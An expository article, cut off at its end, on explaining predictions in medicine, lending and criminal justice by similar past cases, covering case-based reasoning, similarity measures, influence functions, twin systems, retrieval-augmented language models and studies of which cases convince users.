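# Explaining predictions by similar past cases in healthcare, finance and criminal justice

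## What it means to explain a prediction by a past case

Computer programs now estimate whether a breast lump is malignant, whether a borrower will repay and whether a defendant will face new charges. Most of them learn from records of past cases, and many are too complicated for anyone to see directly why they made a particular prediction. A case-based explanation justifies a prediction by showing one or more similar cases from those records.

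*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network (a program that learns its own numerical features from examples) for mammograms. The program highlights the edge of a breast mass, shows similar patches from earlier patients' images, and gives scores for the type of edge and for malignancy. A spiky edge is a typical sign of cancer. The radiologist can compare the new edge with the old ones and overrule the program.

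The lending example is older and involves no network. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) describes a hypothetical financial consultant who faces a difficult credit decision, remembers an earlier company in similar trouble, and recommends refusing the loan.

For *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) wrote software that explained predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend. It found earlier defendants who matched the new defendant on age band, race, seriousness of charge, prior convictions and juvenile record, and reported what percentage of them had the predicted outcome. If nobody matched exactly, it showed the single closest defendant.

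All of these examples have the same few parts. A case is a record of a situation (a patient, an applicant, a defendant) and its outcome. The case base is the collection of past cases, often just the data the program learned from, such as the 1,136 images from 484 patients in the mammogram example or the 4,222 defendants in Dodge and colleagues' study. The new case, also called the focus case in the technical literature, does not yet have an outcome. An outcome is either something that happened, such as a default, or something that somebody decided, such as a refusal, and much of what follows depends on which it is.

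### The case-based reasoning cycle

Reasoning from stored cases predates efforts to explain neural networks. Aamodt and Plaza gave it its usual form, a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise, and retain. A program of this kind could, for example, help assess a breast lesion.

The program first describes the new lesion by features that matter for diagnosis, such as the shape of the mass and the character of its edge. In the retrieval step, it searches the case base for the most similar stored lesion, using a similarity measure, which is a formula that scores how alike two cases are. In the reuse step, it suggests the stored lesion's diagnosis for the new one, adjusted for any important differences between the two patients. In the revision step, a biopsy tests the suggestion, and the program or its user corrects it if it was wrong. Finally, the program retains the new lesion and its confirmed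 diagnosis as another past case. General knowledge, such as a model of anatomy, can support any of these steps.

Most systems that use cases only to explain stop before the revision and retention steps. The software of Dodge and colleagues retrieves defendants and reports their outcomes, but it doesn't revise or retain anything, so a misleading comparison will go uncorrected. Revision is especially difficult in lending because a bank that refuses an applicant never finds out whether that applicant would have repaid.

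The method grew out of research on human memory. In 1982 Roger Schank published a theory that new situations remind people of old ones, which they then reason from. Janet Kolodner, a member of Schank's group at Yale, built on this theory to write CYRUS, a program that answered questions about the travels and meetings of former US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. Aamodt and Plaza consider it the first case-based reasoner. By the end of the 1980s, Phyllis Koton at MIT had built CASEY, a heart failure program that stored each patient's findings with a causal account of the diagnosis.

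A separate line of research on case-based reasoning in law began in the early 1980s. Its landmark program, HYPO, generated arguments about trade secret disputes from actual precedents. *Case-based reasoning and law* (Rissland, Ashley and Branting, 2006) calls it the first true case-based system in the legal domain. *Explainable Case-Based Reasoning* (Schoenborn, Weber and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 261 documents on the explanatory side of case-based reasoning and judged 52 of them relevant. It found a small peak in activity in the early 2000s and a much steeper rise from 2018, when explainable AI as a whole began to grow rapidly.

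### Other explanations of the same decision

A refused borrower could receive quite different explanations. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, showed several styles to people in Britain, using invented decisions about loans, car insurance, promotions and the like. One style was feature attribution, which lists the inputs with a number for how far each pushed the result: one loan applicant had a minus 7 for existing debts. Another stated what would have changed the result. With £2,000 more income, an applicant would have got the loan. (Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation; Binns and colleagues call it sensitivity.)

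Rules are different again, because a rule covers every applicant at once. A credit tutorial for IBM's software toolkit AI Explainability 360 derives one from real applications for home-equity credit lines. The rule predicts repayment trouble for anyone with a risk score of 75 or lower (higher is better) and at most 17 satisfactory credit accounts, or a score of 72 or lower and more than 17 such accounts. These two conditions are the entire model, which classifies about 70% of unseen applicants correctly.

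A past case shows the reader a whole person and how things turned out, but gives no weights or threshold. *A Practical Exploration of the Convergence of Case-Based Reasoning* (Pradeep, Caro-Martínez and Wijekoon, 2024) counts showing the whole case as an advantage, since a list of feature scores can leave out how the facts relate to each other. However, readers have to infer the dividing line between two results from examples, whereas a rule states it, as *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) points out.

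The styles overlap. If a lender shows a refused applicant the most similar past applicant who got the loan (the nearest unlike neighbour), the differences between the two suggest what would have changed the result, so the past case also serves as a counterfactual. The choice of style also depends on the audience. In the IBM tutorial, the rules are for the data scientist who checks the model before use, the similar past borrowers are for the loan officer who makes the final decision, and a contrastive explanation, which names the features whose presence or absence made the difference, is for the customer. Presumably a loan officer, unlike most customers, has seen enough applications to judge whether two are really alike.

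### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

An explanation is built in if the program uses the cases it shows to make its prediction. The simplest example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the most similar past case and copies its outcome. The mammogram network is more complex. It scores an image's resemblance to learned examples, called prototypes, and these scores determine the predicted edge type, which the network then uses to predict malignancy.

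A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run after the prediction. Dodge and colleagues made their forecasts with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability. They searched for matching defendants afterwards, so removing that search would not change any forecast.

Post-hoc procedures can use the model's behaviour to choose the past case. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, explained a neural network that predicted blood alcohol. Their system varies a person's details, feeds each variant to the network, and fits a simple linear model to the predictions to learn which details matter for similar people. It then searches the training data for a similar case, giving most weight to those details. For a man of 79 kg who had drunk 9.9 units over 200 minutes with lunch, the network predicted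 a level of 26. The system retrieved the case of a 70 kg man, also with lunch, who had drunk 9.6 units over 270 minutes and had a level of 21. It added a note that the longer time and the smaller amount both lower the level. The comparison reflects what the network responds to, although the retrieved case played no direct part in computing the prediction.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the prediction. Building the explanation into the model does much to make it faithful, but a faithful explanation can reveal a bad reason for the prediction. When Barnett and colleagues first applied an existing prototype network to mammograms, it scored well on validation images while relying on regions with no medical relevance.

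Builders of early expert systems made a related distinction between describing how a system works and justifying its conclusions. Dodge and colleagues treat case-based explanation as a form of justification. They consider it easy to understand and effective for that purpose, but possibly insufficient as an account of the model. They also consider it the least "sound" of the four styles they tested, where soundness means how truthful each element of an explanation is about the underlying system. I would not condemn it for that, because a justification can be good without describing anything.

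If nine in ten matching defendants faced new charges, that supports a forecast of new charges, however the program calculated it. But a reader may mistake this justification for a description of how the program works, and believe it made the forecast by comparing the defendant with those people.

### Three roles for a past case

How good such a justification is depends on the job the past case is doing, and the job differs between medicine, credit and law.

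In medicine, a past case is evidence about how the world behaves. Aamodt and Plaza describe a physician who, while seeing one patient, is reminded of another from two weeks before. They specify that important symptoms must have prompted the memory, rather than something like hair colour. Symptoms matter because a disease tends to produce the same ones in other patients. The outcome is also a fact about the patient, not something a doctor decided. It therefore makes sense to test the comparison scientifically, by checking whether the similarities are related to the disease, whether the earlier diagnosis was correct, and whether predictions based on such similarities hold up on new patients.

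In credit and in forecasts of reoffending, a past case stands for a sample of similar people. Lenders' models, as the research organisation FinRegLab describes them, compare applicants to data on earlier borrowers with similar characteristics. Two people with identical files may default for unrelated reasons, or only one may default, so a single borrower is very weak evidence and the proportion who defaulted matters more. Some of the people Binns and colleagues interviewed noticed this. One complained of not knowing how many previous customers a decision was based on, and another assumed that the system had looked at more people than the one it named. Dodge and colleagues changed this part of the design by reporting a percentage of matching defendants instead of one similar person. The tests for a case used this way are the same as for any survey: how many people there were, how they came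 to be in the records, whether the person shown is typical, and whether the rate holds across groups.

In law a past case is an authority. Under *stare decisis*, the standard of Anglo-American courts, judges should decide similar cases similarly. Prajescu and Confalonieri add that a precedent governs unless the new case stands out in a significant way. The outcome of a past case is a ruling, and one ruling directly on point can outweigh many loosely related ones because its force does not come from frequency. Under some conditions a precedent may compel a result a fortiori, since a stronger case should win if a weaker one did. To test a precedent, a lawyer asks whether the facts match in the respects that mattered, whether some difference justifies a departure, and whether another precedent points the other way. HYPO used a similar approach, ranking precedents by how closely they bore on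 the dispute and picking the best ones for each side.

A test that suits one role of a past case can be useless for another. For example, we cannot show that a ruling is binding by pointing to a large sample, or that a diagnosis is correct by citing a court's authority.

The field doesn't always determine whether a past case serves as a precedent or as a member of a sample. Data on reoffending record new charges, not judges' rulings, so an earlier defendant in those data is a member of a sample. In credit, a past case can be either. The consultant in Aamodt and Plaza's example uses an earlier case to recommend refusing a loan, whereas the data in the IBM tutorial record whether homeowners fell 90 days behind on payments within two years. A past refusal shows only what a lender did, so a system that presents it as if it were a default misrepresents the lender's habit as evidence of how borrowers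 behave.

### Why cases persuade, and a first doubt

Nugent and Cunningham make the classic argument for explaining by cases. Users may not understand or accept a rule, because it is an abstraction, whereas a past case is real evidence because it happened. A case also stays simple in form however complicated the model is, so nobody has to give up accuracy for readability. And people already explain things to one another by analogy. Some experimental evidence supports the argument. Schoenborn and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey in which users preferred case-based explanations of blood-alcohol predictions to rules or to no explanation. This is a modest finding, because users' preference does not show that they judged the predictions any better.

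Nugent and Cunningham acknowledged that much expert knowledge is built into the similarity measure, so a novice who lacks that knowledge may not see why the case is relevant. Worse, a feature that the two cases share may count against the prediction, but showing the case alone will suggest that it supports the prediction. Four years later, in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, Cunningham and Nugent (2009) reported that presenting only the nearest neighbour has shortcomings, and that systems should select cases for their usefulness as explanations.

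A general doubt about explaining a prediction by a past case is that any two cases are alike in some respects and different in others. In one scenario by Binns and colleagues, a driver named Sarah fails to qualify for the cheapest car insurance. The insurer tells her that the decision rests on thousands of similar cases and offers a previous customer, Claire, as an example.

| | Sarah (new case) | Claire (past case) |
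|---|---|---|
| Age | 35 | 38 |
| Years of driving | 17 | 18 |
| Miles per month | 800 | 850 |
| Speeding | About once every two months | Occasionally |
| Driving at night | 20% | 25% |
| Earlier accidents | One, not at fault | Not given |
| Outcome | To be predicted | One accident in the following year |

Sarah and Claire look similar, but Claire had slightly more experience, which should mean less risk, and drove more miles and more often at night, which should mean more. Someone who thinks experience is decisive will conclude that if even Claire had an accident, Sarah may well have one, while someone who worries about night driving will conclude that Claire ran the greater risk and that Sarah deserves better treatment. The comparison doesn't show which of them is right. Participants raised the same objection. One said that a past employee's poor performance did not mean a similar colleague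 would do badly, because other factors could have affected it.

Lawyers have long faced this problem. Rissland and colleagues observe that *stare decisis* does not specify how to determine similarity, and that similarity can depend on one's viewpoint and on the outcome one wants. In court, the opposing side can contest the comparison, but someone who receives an automated letter about Claire has no opposing brief to read and usually no access to the thousands of other cases.

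Past cases make part of an explanation easy to check. A reader can confirm, for example, that two people share an age band or a number of convictions. It is much harder to check whether the shared features are the ones that matter, and the past case itself cannot show that.

### The COMPAS data

The best-known data set on reoffending gives some reason to be cautious about Nugent and Cunningham's further claim that the past cases are "undoubtedly true" in most applications.

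COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial system that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. For its 2016 investigation *Machine Bias*, the US newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 or 2014, and checked which of them faced new charges within two years. ProPublica's *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'* publishes their criminal history, jail and prison time, demographics and risk scores. The file most relevant to prediction has 7,214 rows, one per defendant, and 53 columns, according to the case study *Predicting Crime*. Few datasets combine real people, a consequential decision, a recorded outcome and free access, and the racial disparity that ProPublica reported made this one an obvious choice for research on fairness. Researchers on explanation, including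 Dodge and colleagues, then used the data too.

ProPublica and Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disagreed about what counts as fair. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants (quoted in mathbabe's *ProPublica report recidivism risk models are racist*, 2016). Northpointe answered that the scores classified black and white defendants correctly at roughly the same rate. ProPublica replied that this was the view of the judges who use the scores, and that defendants wrongly classed as future criminals see it very differently.

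*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports a separate problem with the records: when preparing the two-year files, ProPublica applied a two-year cutoff to defendants who did not reoffend but failed to apply it to those who did. The files therefore contain too many reoffenders. This does not affect the 45% and 23% figures, which concern only people who did not reoffend. But an explanation such as "X% of similar defendants were charged again" would give too high a percentage if it drew on the uncorrected files, even though every defendant it counted was real.

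## How a system picks the similar case, and whether that case produced the prediction

Whether Claire is a fair comparison for Sarah depends on which facts matter most in a driver's record. A program's designers have to decide in advance which facts those are, when they choose its similarity measure.

### Measuring distance

In nearest-neighbour retrieval, the program computes a distance between the new case and every case in the case base, and shows the case with the smallest distance. Pradeep, Caro-Martínez and Wijekoon (2025), in *Empowering Explainable Artificial Intelligence Through Case-Based Reasoning*, note that storing each case as a list of features and values makes comparison straightforward but captures little knowledge of the domain. Some of that knowledge has to go into the distance formula. A common choice is the weighted Euclidean distance between cases a and b:

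d(a, b) = √( w₁(a₁ − b₁)² + w₂(a₂ − b₂)² + … )

Here a₁ and b₁ are the two cases' values for the first feature, and w₁ is that feature's weight. A weight of zero removes the feature from the comparison, and a large weight makes even a small difference affect the result.

Suppose a loan applicant earns £30,000 and missed two payments last year. The lender has three past borrowers to choose from. The numbers in this example are invented.

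| Past borrower | Income | Missed payments | Outcome | Distance, raw figures | Distance, scaled | Distance, scaled, with a weight of 4 on missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £31,000 | 0 | Repaid | 1,000 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| B | £36,000 | 1 | Defaulted | 6,000 | 1.17 | 2.09 |
| C | £42,000 | 2 | Repaid | 12,000 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

With raw figures, one pound of income counts as much as one missed payment, so income outweighs everything else and the applicant is shown borrower A, who repaid. If the lender keeps the same records but divides income differences by £10,000, roughly the gap between typical borrowers, the nearest case is B, who defaulted. If the lender then gives missed payments four times the weight, the nearest case is C, who repaid.

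Real systems usually estimate the scale from the data. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) reproduces a formula that divides the difference on each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (the typical distance of a case from the middle value) and adds up the results. This removes the effect of units such as pounds, but it doesn't determine how much each feature should count, because a difference can be large relative to the rest of the data and still have nothing to do with repayment.

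Weights can come from an expert or from a predictive model. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019) distinguishes global weights, which are the same for every new case, from local weights, which the program computes separately for each one. Local weights can be more realistic, since a missed payment may be more informative about one kind of borrower than another. But with local weights, the program may judge which past borrower is "most similar" by a different standard for each of two refused applicants, which makes the comparisons harder to audit.

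### Learned similarity

A neural network converts an X-ray, layer by layer, into a series of vectors (long lists of numbers) and computes its prediction from the last one. Since an X-ray has no short list of features to weight, a retrieval program can measure the distance between vectors instead of between images. The same method works for text and loan files.

Ordinary training arranges the vectors so that the outcomes are easy to separate, but it doesn't require neighbours to look alike to a person. A retired homeowner and a young engineer applying for loans may be neighbours because both are low risks. Two chest X-rays might be neighbours because they share a faint pattern that no radiologist would notice. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) describe a network that distinguished butterflies from moths very accurately,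 yet in one example the nearest neighbour by its vectors didn't look much like the test image.

Their remedy was to train on human judgements of similarity as well. People looked at a reference image and two others, and chose which of the two was closer to it. Training then pursued two goals with equal weight. One was to classify correctly. The other was to minimise a penalty for each human judgement:

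max( d(reference, chosen) − d(reference, rejected) + 1, 0 )

The penalty is zero only when the chosen image is closer to the reference than the rejected one by at least 1. Laypeople shown examples selected with the resulting vectors classified chest X-rays for pneumonia with 79.1% accuracy, 15.3% higher than with examples from an ordinary network.

A simulation in the same work, using two fictional species of insect, shows a limit of matching human judgement. Head and body size determine the species, while tail length and texture are irrelevant. A simulated observer sees the nearest example of each species and picks the one that looks more similar. The examples led to the right answer every time when the observer gave all four features equal weight, but accuracy fell to 76% when the observer looked only at tail length and texture, even though the vectors were trained on that observer's own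 judgements. Human-like similarity could benefit a skilled clinician a great deal, but a novice who attends to the wrong features would get examples that suit those mistakes.

### The nearest unlike neighbour

The nearest unlike neighbour, the most similar case with the opposite outcome, also depends on the distance formula. Suppose the lender in the invented example predicts default and refuses the loan. On the scaled figures with equal weights, the nearest borrower who repaid is C, who missed as many payments as the applicant but earned £12,000 more, so the applicant will conclude that income was the problem. On the raw figures, the nearest is A, who earned almost the same but missed no payments, so the applicant will conclude that the missed payments were the problem.

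Keane and Smyth describe an app that predicts whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. An 80 kg man who has drunk six units in an hour on an empty stomach is over the limit. A useful contrast is another 80 kg man who also drank six units on an empty stomach, but over an hour and a half, and was under the limit. An 80 kg woman who drank 6.5 units over three hours on a full stomach was also under the limit, but comparing her with him is useless because they differ in four respects and there is no way to tell which of them made the difference.

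Keane and Smyth count a contrasting case as good if it differs from the new case in at most two features. They base this limit on psychological research in which people learned unfamiliar categories more easily from single-feature changes, but acknowledge that nobody had specifically tested the idea on explanations of AI.

They then looked for such contrasts in 20 widely used data sets by comparing all pairs of cases with different outcomes. In nearly every data set, fewer than 1% of the pairs differed in only one or two features. In a credit data set with 653 applicants and 15 features, practically all of the roughly 106,000 pairs differed in more than four features. The same was true of practically all pairs in a breast cancer data set with 699 cases and only nine features.

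These figures make the shortage look somewhat worse than it is. The count required exact matches, so incomes of £30,000 and £30,001 would have counted as different. It also counted pairs, although a new case needs only one good partner. When Keane and Smyth allowed a small tolerance, just over 20% of the cases in a shellfish data set had a good contrast, although almost none of its pairs had qualified before. In a liver disease data set, 4% did. The average across the five data sets they studied further was about 11%, so most people who asked for a good contrast would still not get one.

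They build the missing contrast from an existing one. Suppose an applicant, Priya, has no good contrast. The program looks for two past applicants who had opposite outcomes and differ in at most two features, one of whom resembles Priya. If the two differ only in income and length of employment, the program copies Priya's file and replaces those values with the ones from the other person in the pair. It then runs the predictive model on the new file. If the prediction changes, the file becomes Priya's contrast. If not, the program tries the corresponding values from other past applicants who had the desired outcome, starting with those most like her.

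Copying values from a pair raised the share of cases with a good contrast from 11% to just over 40% on average, and trying further values raised it to just under 94%. However, the resulting contrast is no longer a past case. Its individual values come from real people, but perhaps nobody ever had that combination of them, and its outcome is a prediction. It shows Priya how the lender's model behaves, but a lender should not present it as evidence that anyone like her repaid a loan.

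### The most similar case and the most influential case

The past case most similar to the new one, the case that most influenced the prediction, and the case that would be most convincing may be three different cases.

A second invented example shows the difference between similarity and influence. A lender predicts how many payments an applicant will miss by fitting a straight line to data on four past borrowers. For a new applicant with three existing loans, the line predicts five missed payments. The last column gives the prediction after the lender deletes one borrower and refits the line.

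| Past borrower | Existing loans | Missed payments | Prediction without this borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 3 | 4.7 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 5.6 |
| F | 3 | 5 | 5.0 |
| G | 4 | 7 | 4.0 |

F is the most similar borrower, with exactly as many loans as the applicant, and would probably also be the most convincing one to show. Yet deleting F changes nothing, because F lies exactly on the line that the other three produce. Deleting G lowers the prediction by a whole payment. A letter that cites F would illustrate the prediction well and give a false idea of where it came from. (F isn't worthless as data. If the lender lost some of the other records, F would start to matter. Deleting one case at a time tends to miss cases that back each other up.)

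With four borrowers, anyone can refit the line four times. With 100,000 borrowers and a large network, retraining once per borrower is out of the question. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. If n is the number of past cases, then the effect of deleting one of them is approximately

change in loss on the new case ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(new)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(past)

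The loss L measures how wrong the model is about a case. The gradient ∇L describes how that loss changes as each of the model's parameters changes slightly. The Hessian H describes how sharply the average loss over all the past cases curves around the current parameters, and so how tightly the data as a whole constrain them. Read from right to left, the formula starts with the past case's gradient, estimates how far the parameters would move if that case were removed, and converts the movement into a change in the loss on the new case. A positive result means the past case helped, since the model would do worse on the new case without it.

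If the new case has no outcome yet, the calculation can use the predicted outcome. As *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) explains, a positive score then means that the model would be less confident in its prediction if it had been trained without the past case.

Koh and Liang show two ways in which influence differs from similarity in logistic regression. Past cases that the model fits badly have more influence, so outliers can dominate. Cases that are unusual in a direction in which the rest of the data vary little also have more influence, because few other cases constrain the model in that direction. In a task with handwritten digits, some training images of a 7 even made the model less sure that another 7 was a 7. When a network correctly classified a photograph of a fish, some of the most helpful training images were of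 dogs.

Koh and Liang used influence scores to trace a medical model's errors to its training data. They trained the model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The original data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. They removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, which left three readmissions among four children, and the model then made wrong predictions for many of the children it was tested on. The model's coefficients didn't reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. But for one child whose prediction was wrong, the influence scores of the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as large as those of the next most influential patients. The three readmitted children had pushed the prediction towards the error, and the fourth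 had pushed against it. A developer who sees these scores will know that the data contain too few children, whereas a doctor shown only the most similar patient would see one plausible-looking child and have no warning of the problem.

### How far to trust influence scores

The formula assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. This is true of standard forms of logistic regression, but generally not of neural networks. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual effects in a small image network, which they retrained from its existing parameters rather than from scratch. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared the estimates with full retraining and found that they agreed well for logistic regression but poorly for neural networks.

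Most of the gap between the estimated scores and the results of retraining came from three sources. The estimates describe small adjustments to an existing model, whereas full retraining starts from random parameters and can arrive at different final ones. The usual calculation adds a term to keep the mathematics stable, which also holds the parameters near their current values. Developers also often stop training early, so retraining partly measures the effect of training for longer. Bae and colleagues conclude that the scores are instead good estimates of how the model would change if one case were removed while its other predictions were kept much as they were. This is enough for finding mislabelled records, but it doesn't show whether a lender would have decided differently about a refused applicant without a particular past borrower.

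Another difficulty is that the same data can produce different models, because training usually starts from random parameters and takes the cases in random order. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore try to predict the range of outputs that repeated training would give. They found training examples that drastically change this range without necessarily changing the average, and a method that looks only at averages would miss them. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) notes that adding noise to the data or removing a few examples can also considerably alter the ranking of influential cases.

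In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoid much of this by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data. They then compute the influence exactly by working backwards through the training steps. When they removed random 1% portions of an image network's training data, their predictions of the effect had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual effect, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For a language model with two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

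This is a big improvement, but it applies only if small changes in a case's weight affect the final model smoothly, and Ilyas and Engstrom warn that many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. A follow-up, *MathaMAGICal* (2026), found that the validity of the scores depends on the training recipe. A bank that wanted to tell customers which past borrowers shaped a decision would probably have to plan for it before training the model. The tests also removed many cases at a time, so they provide less evidence about whether the method can pick out one borrower from thousands.

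### Testing the cases that a system shows

Whether a post-hoc case is faithful depends on how the system describes it. "This borrower's case changed the decision" is a claim about influence. "The model treats you much like this borrower" is a weaker claim and easier to support. But even the weaker claim can be false if the program compares only raw incomes and missed payments, because it will then show the same borrower whatever model the lender uses.

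*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) tests whether the choice of similar cases depends on the trained model. The researchers ranked the training cases by relevance to a new case, once using a trained model and once using a model with random parameters. If the two rankings agree, the explanation doesn't depend on what the model learned. Two other tests check whether the explanation is plausible. In the first, the top-ranked case should belong to the class that the model predicted, which rules out explanations such as "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog". In the second, the researchers merge several classes into one, such as cats and frogs into "animals", and the top-ranked case for a cat should still be a cat.

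They tried 14 measures on images, texts and tables. The results for four of them, averaged over the experiments, show how much the choice matters:

| Measure | Depends on the model | Top case in the predicted class | Top case in the same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | No | 62% | 64% |
| Distance between last-layer vectors | Yes | 88% | 63% |
| Influence function | Yes | 37% | 31% |
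| Cosine similarity of gradients | Yes | 99.6% | 75% |

The cosine similarity of gradients is high when two cases would change the model's parameters in the same direction, regardless of the size of each change. Influence functions take size into account, so they repeatedly selected the same few extreme training images for quite different test images.

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine measure, which seems right for an explanation that people will accept. Influence functions may still find influential cases despite their low score. If a picture of a dog helped a network to recognise a fish, it would fail the class test, even though citing it would be a true explanation that sounded absurd. The cosine measure scores well partly because a case's gradient depends on its recorded outcome, which Hanawa and colleagues show favours cases whose outcome agrees with the prediction. Its score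 of 99.6% therefore means that it reliably finds cases that agree with the prediction, not that it finds the cases the prediction depended on.

### Twin systems

A twin system pairs an opaque neural network with a nearest-neighbour program that uses the same data. The network makes the predictions and its twin finds cases to explain them. Nugent and Cunningham's blood-alcohol system was an early example. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) gives a general definition in which the two programs run separately, but the twin's search is guided by some description of what the network has learned, such as the importance of each feature.

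Keane and colleagues prefer to describe each case by its feature contributions. A feature's contribution is its activation (how strongly it is present in the case) multiplied by its connection weight (how much it counts towards the predicted outcome). If the twin searched by activations alone, it might match two patients on a feature that played no part in the diagnosis. Searching by contributions finds past cases in which similar features led the network to predict the same outcome. It also makes the twin's predictions agree better with the network's, which Keane and colleagues take as evidence that the twin has captured how the network makes its predictions.

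Such agreement supports the claim that the network treats two cases alike. It does not show that the past case influenced the prediction, because the twin does not test what the network would predict without that case. A search that favours cases with the predicted outcome will also miss evidence against that outcome.

Twins can still help explain a network's mistakes. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019) describes an image of a 6 that a network read as a 0. The nearest training images looked like a 6 but were labelled 0, so anyone who saw them could trace the mistake to the labels. In user tests by Kenny and colleagues, which Keane and colleagues summarise, explanatory cases made people view the network's individual errors more favourably, but not the network as a whole. People may have understood the errors better, but a plausible neighbour could also make a wrong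 diagnosis look reasonable.

The risk grows when the designer chooses examples for their effect on the user. Liu and colleagues point out that if a system predicts with one set of vectors and picks its examples with another that only imitates human vision, the examples persuade the user rather than justify the prediction. In their insect simulation, they also tried a deliberately slanted selection, showing the nearest example of the predicted species and the most distant example of the other. The simulated observer then chose the predicted species every time, even when judging only by the irrelevant tail and texture. The model was always right in that simulation, but the same selection would presumably have worked just as well for a wrong prediction.

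### Language models given past cases

A language model, a network trained to continue text, can draw on past cases from its training data or on cases that a search program finds and adds to the prompt with the question. The second method is called retrieval-augmented generation. A doctor could get an assessment that cites three similar patients, but the model might have given the same assessment without them.

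The training text that best supports a model's answer is often not the text that influenced the answer. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found that, for a model with eight billion parameters, an old word-matching method called BM25 was better than the best influence method at finding passages that state a given fact. Flaws in the influence method may explain some of the difference, but passages that don't state a fact can also affect whether a model gets it right.

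Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues published a more controlled test in *Under the Influence* (November 2026). They trained one model with the sentences that support a fact and another without them, and kept only the facts that the first model knew and the second did not, so they knew the removed sentences had mattered. They then checked whether influence functions would find those sentences. For facts learned from Wikipedia, at most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were the right kind. With one of the methods, 66% of the top-ranked sentences named only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris without France. Results were better for some points of grammar, reaching 86% for one construction. The models were very small by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently. Even so, a language model's developer who offers "the training record behind this answer"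 needs to show more than a high influence score.

Cases in the prompt are easier to study because removing one doesn't require retraining the model. But a model can cite a case without using it. *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025) reports that models given retrieved documents still produce answers that are incorrect or unfaithful to the documents, and that existing methods of linking answers to sources have major limitations. It argues that a citation should come with direct evidence that the document affected the answer.

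That work concerns documents in general. To get such evidence for past cases, one could run the same question with the cited patient, without the patient, and with the patient's outcome reversed. If the answer never changes, the patient is at most an illustration. If the answer follows the reversed outcome even when the patient has little in common with the new one, the model is copying outcomes without comparing the cases. A model uses past cases as its citations suggest only if its answer changes with the outcome of a relevant patient but not with that of an irrelevant one.

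### Which case convinces people

The most similar past case is not always the most convincing. In a 2006 study by Doyle and colleagues, a system recommended whether to admit or discharge patients with bronchiolitis, a lung infection. People preferred cases closer to the dividing line between the two decisions over the most similar cases. If a similar but less ill patient was only just ill enough to be admitted, the recommendation to admit the new patient looks safer. But the preference didn't hold for blood alcohol or for a third set of medical decisions. *Cases are King* (Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, 2023) describes this study and reports a larger comparison carried out at Indiana University.

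The analysis covered 89 people, each of whom used a system that predicted whether a pub visitor was over the alcohol limit. Some participants entered all the visitor's details at once. Others answered a series of questions that narrowed down the search, which let them see something of how the system found its case. Each participant then judged 12 predictions. The explanation was either the nearest neighbour alone, the nearest neighbour with a table or text pointing out the similarities and differences, or the nearest neighbour together with the nearest unlike neighbour. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether the explanation was good, whether it was convincing, and whether they would trust the system in future.

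Seeing the retrieval process made no significant difference to any of the ratings, and neither did pointing out the similarities, compared with showing the case alone. The version that added the nearest unlike neighbour scored about 0.4 points lower on goodness than the version with the table. Gates and colleagues had expected the opposite. They find the results encouraging for systems with learned similarity, since people may be satisfied with a case even if they can't see how the system found it.

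The researchers had chosen the 12 visitors so that about half of the predictions would be wrong, and they didn't tell the participants which ones. None of the four kinds of explanation got negative ratings overall. The correctness of the prediction did affect all the ratings, so participants noticed errors to some extent, but they were fairly content with a system that was wrong about half the time. With a system this unreliable, a contrasting case that lowers trust may be useful. The contrasts could also have been poor, since Keane and Smyth found that good contrasts were rare in blood-alcohol data too.

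The participants were mostly young, and 90% had a background in science or technology. They were also judging a subject that most people know something about. A patient looking at someone else's scan has much less knowledge to rely on, and Gates and colleagues expect explanations of similarity to be more useful in such complex fields.

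## When a past case compels an outcome

An ordinary distance formula squares each difference between two cases or ignores its sign, so the result doesn't show whether a difference helps or hurts a conclusion. A past borrower who missed two more payments than the applicant is as distant as an otherwise identical one who missed two fewer. But if both of them repaid, the borrower with the worse record is a much better argument for lending to the applicant.

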